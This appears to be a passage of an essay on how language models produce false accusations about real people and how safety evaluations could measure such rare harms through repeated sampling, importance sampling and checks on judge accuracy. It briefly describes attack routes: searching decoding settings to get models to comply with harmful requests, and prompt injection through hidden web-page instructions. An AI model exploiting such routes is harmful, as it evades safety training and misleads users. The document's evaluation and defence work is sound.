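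False alarms also matter. Suppose an answer service produces 1,000 names and dates, of which 50 are invented, and the detector catches 80% of the invented ones but wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. If the service deleted all 135 flagged details, it would lose 95 true ones to remove 40 false ones. That loss is not worth accepting for birthplaces, but it may be for statements about crimes, sexual conduct or illness, so a provider could reserve the detector for those subjects.

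How a system responds to an alarm matters more than the alarm itself. Lowering the temperature would not stop an accusation that the model ranks as most likely, but searching for a source, or declining to state the claim when there is none, could. The detector would then provide most of the protection and the decoder very little. The detector also needs access to the model's activations, so only providers and people who run open-weight models can use it.

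### Search results and namesakes

Many chatbots now search the web and add the pages they find to the prompt. A false statement can come from one of these pages instead of from the model's memory, and a strict decoder will reproduce it. If a retrieved page reports the fraud conviction of another woman with the engineer's name, the model might give the accusation a probability of 0.97. A temperature of 0.5 raises that to 0.999. The false claim about Jeffery Battle, the technology expert with a terrorist namesake, was a mix-up of this kind.

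Comparing several answers does not solve the problem either. If all five answers rely on the same page about the wrong woman, they will agree, and a voting rule will treat the conviction as well established. Running a separate search for each answer would make agreement more informative, but pages about a famous namesake could still dominate all the results.

A better time to intervene is before the model starts writing. The program can compare the birth year, employer and home town on each page with the details it has about the person in the question, and drop the pages that don't match. When the question gives only a name, it can ask the user which person they mean. Providers can also restrict where a model searches. OpenAI's healthcare versions, released on November 24, search a dedicated index of medical sources. An equivalent for people could be limited to reliable biographical sources,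 although it would be little help with anyone who has never appeared in them.

A search-based answer can contain errors that its sources don't. In *Keene v. Google*, the page the summaries cited contained none of the false statements. If the source is accurate and the error is one of the model's less likely continuations, a lower temperature can help.

### Errors made before the visible answer

Reasoning models write a long working text before the answer, and a false claim can enter there. Suppose in 5% of runs the working text includes the false claim that the engineer has a fraud conviction, and the visible answer repeats it in 98% of those runs. Then 4.9% of readers see the accusation. If the provider applies a temperature of 0.5 to the visible answer only, the 98% becomes almost 100%, and the share of readers who see the accusation rises slightly to 5.0%.

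To prevent the error, the strict setting would have to cover the working text too. That might remove some unlikely mistakes, but reasoning depends partly on trying different approaches, and strict decoding causes repetition in long texts, which could be a serious problem over thousands of tokens. Reasoning can also correct errors, for example when the working text includes a statement that no source supports the conviction. Each model needs to be tested to find out whether reasoning adds more false claims about people than it removes.

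Customers cannot easily find out where such an error began. Reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and since Opus 4.7 Anthropic has returned the reasoning text blank unless the customer asks for a summary. That summary might omit the sentence in which the model first falsely stated that the engineer had a criminal record.

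## Should safety evaluations report the whole sampling distribution?

A customer who cannot change a model's decoder can still measure its effects by asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears. Most tests of whether models resist harmful requests instead collect a single greedy answer per prompt, as Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues point out in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2026). Chatbot users usually receive random samples, and some of these may contain an accusation that the greedy answer does not.

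There are two proposals for changing this. One is to draw many answers at the setting the product uses and report how often they are harmful, which is what someone needs if they worry about what a chatbot is telling people about them today. The other is to run the same test under several decoders, such as greedy decoding and temperatures of 0.7 and 1, and publish a result for each, which is what a developer needs to choose a decoder.

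Researchers have no standard sampling settings for safety evaluations. *Token Buncher* (2025) measures harmful answers at a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 50, which it describes as the most common sampling configuration. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) sets the temperature to 0 where it can and otherwise uses the provider's defaults, which it describes as deterministic or low in randomness. That description does not fit every provider, since Claude Fable 5.1 accepts only a temperature of 1. *SafeTune* (2026) draws three answers per prompt at each model's default settings. Harm rates from these papers would not be comparable even if all three had used the same prompts.

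Comparing decoding settings matters most for open-weight models, because the people who run them can choose any decoder. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, cite earlier work in which researchers got models to comply with harmful requests just by searching for the right decoding settings. When the provider of a closed model has removed the sampling settings, only the provider can compare them. Outsiders can still sample the model repeatedly, and the results are easier to interpret because every customer has the same settings.

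### How small risks add up

The per-query risk, q, is the probability that one sampled answer to a given question contains the harmful claim. If k people ask the question and the model draws each answer independently, the chance that at least one of them sees the claim is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 0.001 and k = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. Other values show how quickly the chance grows:

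| Per-query risk | At least one in 100 answers | At least one in 1,000 | At least one in 10,000 | Average number in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 1 |

If the most probable answer is harmless and greedy decoding finds it, a greedy test reports zero risk in every row.

The chance of at least one harmful answer is a natural measure when an attacker can keep asking for weapon instructions until one attempt succeeds. Damage to a reputation, however, grows with each additional reader. Among 10,000 answers, a false accusation is almost certain to appear whether the risk per answer is 1% or 0.1%, but about 100 readers see it at 1% and about 10 at 0.1%. The average number of accusations, k × q (the number of answers times the risk per answer), is therefore more informative for the person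 concerned. The chance of at least one matters more after a complaint, when a single recurrence can become evidence that the company failed to fix the problem.

A company that promises to erase a false claim faces the same difficulty. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) examines unlearning, extra training meant to make a model forget particular information. Judged by greedy answers, the training seemed to have worked, but ordinary sampling recovered much of the supposedly forgotten material with every leading method tested. A company that checked one greedy answer after an erasure request could tell the person in good faith that the claim was gone while other users still received it.

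Scholten and colleagues reduce these leaks by training the model to give less varied answers to questions about the forgotten material, while keeping its other answers varied. This would help with a false accusation only if the answer the model settles on is harmless.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues measured how much a greedy test can miss. They took 313 harmful requests from a public collection called StrongREJECT, including one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Five open models answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1, and an automatic judge decided which answers were harmful.

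| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy test found five requests that drew a harmful answer, and repeated sampling found about 230. One harmful answer in 10,000 was enough for a request to count, so a request could be counted even if the model rarely complied with it. The greedy test still put the models in roughly the right order, with Phi-4 and Olmo having the lowest rates on both measures. It could therefore help a buyer compare the models' safety, but not estimate how often harm would occur.

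In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against judging models by their greedy answers. They sort prompts into three groups: those that are safe under both greedy decoding and repeated sampling, those that look safe only under greedy decoding, and those with a harmful greedy answer. They argue that the second group accounts for more of the risk as models improve. Their table gives Llama-3.1-8B a harm rate of 6% with greedy decoding and 32% when a harmful answer in any of eight samples counts. But according to the caption, the trend comes from simulations, so the table illustrates the argument but adds little evidence for it.

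Applying the measurements by Angell and colleagues to false claims about people is an inference. They tested models that had learned to refuse requests for harmful help, and measured how often the refusals failed. A request for a biography is not harmful, and the model may have had no training that specifically discourages false accusations. The per-query risk could therefore be much higher than for weapon instructions, or close to zero for most names. The same calculation for repeated use applies in either case, but the rates must be measured on questions about people.

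### Estimating a rare answer with fewer samples

Plain sampling is inefficient for rare events. If the true risk is 0.1%, a test with 1,000 answers finds one harmful answer on average and none at all 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws the answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more readily, then corrects for the alteration:

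estimated q = (1/n) × Σ_i h(x_i) × p(x_i) / u(x_i)

Here x_i is one of the n sampled answers, and h is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. That answer has probability p under the original model and u under the altered copy.

Suppose the original model falsely accuses the invented engineer of fraud with a probability of 0.001, always in the same words, and the altered copy does so with a probability of 0.2. About 200 of 1,000 answers from the copy will contain the accusation. Each is given a weight of 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005, so the weights add up to about 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the original model's risk of about 0.001. This estimate is much steadier than one from sampling the original model directly because it relies on about 200 accusations instead of about one.

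In the tests on harmful requests, 1,000 answers from the altered copies generally gave about the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary samples. Across all their tests, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internal activations, both to make the copy and to compute the probabilities, so only the provider can use it on a closed model.

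Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling to study hallucination, with 20 questions designed to elicit made-up answers. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, an invented animal. Llama-3.1-8B generated one answer stating that it could find no reliable information and another giving a Latin name and a habitat. A question about the details of a conviction that never happened also assumes something false, and a test that collected only the cautious answer would miss the invented one.

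For both models in this test, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The advantage was smaller than for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because hallucinations were more common. The method is probably unnecessary for ordinary errors in biographies, because a handful of plain samples would find many of them. It is more useful for rare accusations, but researchers have not yet shown that they can build an altered copy that makes the same accusations as the original, only more often.

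### Does the wording matter more?

Sampling one prompt 10,000 times gives a precise risk estimate only for that wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, none intended to defeat the safety training. The estimated risk often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings. Qwen2.5-7B had a risk of 0.02% when the question was about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 45% when it was about how xenophobic beliefs "can be most potently spread".

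That example uses the most harmful of the 25 rewrites, so it shows how large the effect can be rather than its usual size. Some of the smallest estimates, such as a risk of five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request, are also impossible to check by direct sampling. The high estimates are more trustworthy, because ordinary sampling of the riskiest rewrites produced harmful answers sooner.

An evaluator with a fixed budget can find more problems by testing more wordings of a question, but still needs to sample each wording repeatedly. Suppose the question about the engineer has ten common wordings, nine of which never produce an accusation, while the tenth produces one in 5% of answers. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and samples it 300 times has a 10% chance of discovering the problem. Sampling each wording 30 times raises that chance to 79% with the same total number of samples.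 Sampling each wording only once would give a 5% chance.

The system message, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's question, can also affect the measured risk. When Beyer and colleagues left it out while testing an automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 47%. A risk measured on the model alone may therefore be wrong for a product built on it.

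### When the judge is wrong more often than the model

Nobody can read millions of answers, so repeated sampling depends on an automatic judge. When a harm is rare, that judge must be extremely accurate. Suppose 100,000 answers about the engineer include 100 false accusations, a risk of 0.1%. If the judge catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless answers, it adds 999 false alarms. About ten of every eleven flags are then wrong, and the apparent risk is 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

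This problem is worse when a single flag is enough to count a prompt as harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 samples each. Angell and colleagues found that Olmo failed on 17.9% of requests, so if false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, they could have affected at most about one in 50,000 of its answers.

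However, the judge may have made more mistakes with the other models. Beyer and colleagues compared the StrongREJECT judge with another popular one on more than five million answers. The gap between the two judges' results varied by up to 24% from one model to another and by up to 25% for particular attacks. Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers who count a success after many attempts allow for false alarms and check the flagged answers by hand.

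Importance sampling does not solve this problem, because it estimates the probability that the judge will flag an answer, whether or not the judge is right. If the judge wrongly flags an answer that the original model gives often, such as an ordinary refusal, that error can carry a large weight in the estimate.

Checking every flag is feasible, since the evaluator in the example would read 1,099 answers instead of 100,000. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the accusations the judge missed. To estimate how many it missed, an evaluator could insert known false accusations into otherwise harmless biographies and count how many the judge flags.

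The usual checks of a judge's accuracy use too few answers for rare harms. *When Choices Become Risks* compares its judges with human labels on 300 answers, and Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 by hand for each new attack or defence. A judge that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless answers could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 1%, ten times the risk in this example.

### When greedy decoding overstates the risk

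Joshi and colleagues and Scholten and colleagues both emphasise harm that greedy decoding hides. Greedy decoding can also overstate harm, because it returns the same answer every time, even if most sampled answers would differ. Beyer and colleagues mention a similar problem with attacks, where a prompt that works under greedy decoding may not work reliably when the model samples.

Suppose an evaluator tests 200 people. For ten of them, a false accusation is the most probable answer, with a probability of 0.4. For the other 190, the accusation has a probability of 0.001. Greedy decoding produces accusations against ten of the 200, or 5%. The average risk under plain sampling is (10 × 0.4 + 190 × 0.001) / 200, or about 2.1%. The greedy test therefore overstates the average risk by more than a factor of two, but it shows no risk for the other 190 people. Under plain sampling, each of them would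 face about ten accusations if 10,000 users asked about them.

One random answer per person would give the right average over many such tests. But an average can hide the few people whom the model accuses nearly every time, and only repeated answers about the same person can identify them.

### A report on 200 people

A developer could publish a test of 200 people in five groups of 40:

- celebrities
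- people with rarely viewed Wikipedia pages
- professionals who have a public web page but no Wikipedia article
- private volunteers
- people whose names appear near crimes they did not commit, such as whistleblowers, court reporters and namesakes of convicted criminals

Private people should take part only with their consent. They can also mark the errors themselves, as Monperrus did with his own biographies.

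Evaluators should ask three kinds of question about each person and report the results for each kind separately: a request for a biography, a neutral question about whether the person has a criminal record, and a question that wrongly assumes a conviction. Ten wordings of each, with 30 answers per wording, give 300 answers per person for each kind of question and 180,000 in all. Evaluators should keep the product's normal settings, system message and search tools in place. The report should state the model version and the date, because an update can change every rate.

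No accusation in 300 answers does not mean zero risk. Scholten and colleagues use a standard upper limit for this situation, which for n answers without any harmful one, at 95% confidence, is

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well from about 30 answers upward:

| Answers without an accusation | Upper limit on q | Accusations still possible among 10,000 readers, on average |
|---|---|---|
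| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 3 | 63% | 6,300 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Three answers per prompt, the number used in *SafeTune*, can therefore reveal common harms but provide almost no information about rare ones. In the proposed test, the 1% limit applies to a person's average risk over the ten wordings, and the limit for any single wording is 9.5%. Some people will also look safer than they are. If all 200 had a true risk of 1%, about ten would still have no accusations in 300 answers. A limit that holds for all 200 people at once, with 95% confidence, is about 8.3/n, or 2.8% for 300 answers.

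The evaluation should then run a second round on the 20 people with the highest rates, using 3,000 new answers for each kind of question. The highest rates in any noisy test are partly due to chance, so using the same answers to select people and to measure their risk would exaggerate that risk. The report should give the mean rate, the share of people with rates above 0.1% and above 1%, and the second-round rates for the worst affected.

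Safety evaluations should count false claims separately by severity. One class could cover harmless mistakes, such as a wrong birth year, another false statements that damage a career, such as an invented dismissal, and a third false claims of crime, sexual misconduct or serious illness. A single severity score from 0 to 1 would be less precise. After 300 answers with no harm, Scholten and colleagues' general method for such scores gives an upper limit of about 7%, compared with 1% for a yes-or-no count.

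Safety evaluations, like any comparison of decoders, should report abstentions and supported claims per answer alongside harm rates. In the *SafeTune* tests, for example, Llama-3.2-1B and a small DeepSeek model gave few harmful answers, but they often said only that they could not help. Their answers were also less relevant to the prompts than those of the more harmful models.

The cost is modest for a large company. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens and 400 tokens per answer, the 180,000 answers cost $3,600. If the model also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, the total rises to $21,600. The second round doubles these amounts. If a judge flags 1% of the first round, people have to read 1,800 answers, which takes 60 hours at two minutes each.

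University researchers have less money, and Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests let them try out ideas quickly. But much of the expense in safety research comes from searching for attacks, which this test does not need. By default, one widely used attack runs the model 256,000 times for a single prompt. A smaller team could test the model on 20 people and publish the wider limits that come with fewer answers.

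Two hundred people are too few to find every problem. If 1% of all people have a high risk, a random sample of 200 includes at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. If only 0.1% do, the probability falls to 18%. Angell and colleagues use the same kind of calculation in reverse to forecast the worst case among new prompts:

P(worst risk among n prompts > τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n

F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with a risk of at most τ. Researchers estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst risks among the rest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies a similar approach to whole deployments and notes that such forecasts depend on future questions resembling the tested ones. It suggests building the test from past use or a small trial release. For names, even past use may be a poor guide, because someone nobody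 has asked about can suddenly appear in the news.

Joshi and colleagues want evaluators to publish the sampled answers where possible, so that others can reanalyse them. In this case, that would put thousands of false accusations about real people online, where search tools and future models could pick them up. The developer could publish the rates without names, give each participant their own results and let an outside auditor inspect the answers.

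Testing several decoders on all 200 people would take several times as much work, so the developer could limit that comparison to the people in the second round. It would show whether the model's errors about them vary between samples or stay the same, and so whether a lower temperature is likely to reduce those errors.

### What developers already disclose

OpenAI already reports how the risk of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts. The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes an outside test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of the model. The card gives the estimated chance of at least one success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. At 15 attempts, the estimate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

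Reporting success rates at several attempt counts helps show how risk is spread across attack scenarios. A success rate of 8.5% at 15 attempts could mean that every scenario has about a 0.6% chance of success per attempt, or that 8.5% of scenarios succeed every time and the rest never do. The single-attempt rate would distinguish these possibilities, because it would be about 0.6% in the first case and 8.5% in the second. For accusations, the same comparison would distinguish a small risk shared by everyone from a consistent error about a few people.

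OpenAI's jailbreak test is stricter because the model passes only if none of its n attempts gives unsafe help. OpenAI could apply the same rule to the user-flagged errors in its hallucination test by asking each question 300 times and reporting how many of the errors reappear at least once.

Before releasing Astra, the company also simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted signs of misconduct to estimate how often they would occur in realistic use. A similar simulation with questions users ask about people could estimate the average rate of false accusations, although it would rarely include the most obscure people.

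According to the notes in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers Anthropic's tests for invented facts and resistance to false premises. A question that wrongly assumes someone was convicted of a crime contains a false premise, so Anthropic could extend these tests by using real names and sampling several answers to each question.

Outside evaluators sometimes report the component results that a single score hides. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the AA-Omniscience Index, a test that rewards recalling facts and penalizes inventing them, and first on its accuracy component. But it ranked only 15th on the component that measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know. That ranking is more relevant to claims about a private person with no public record.
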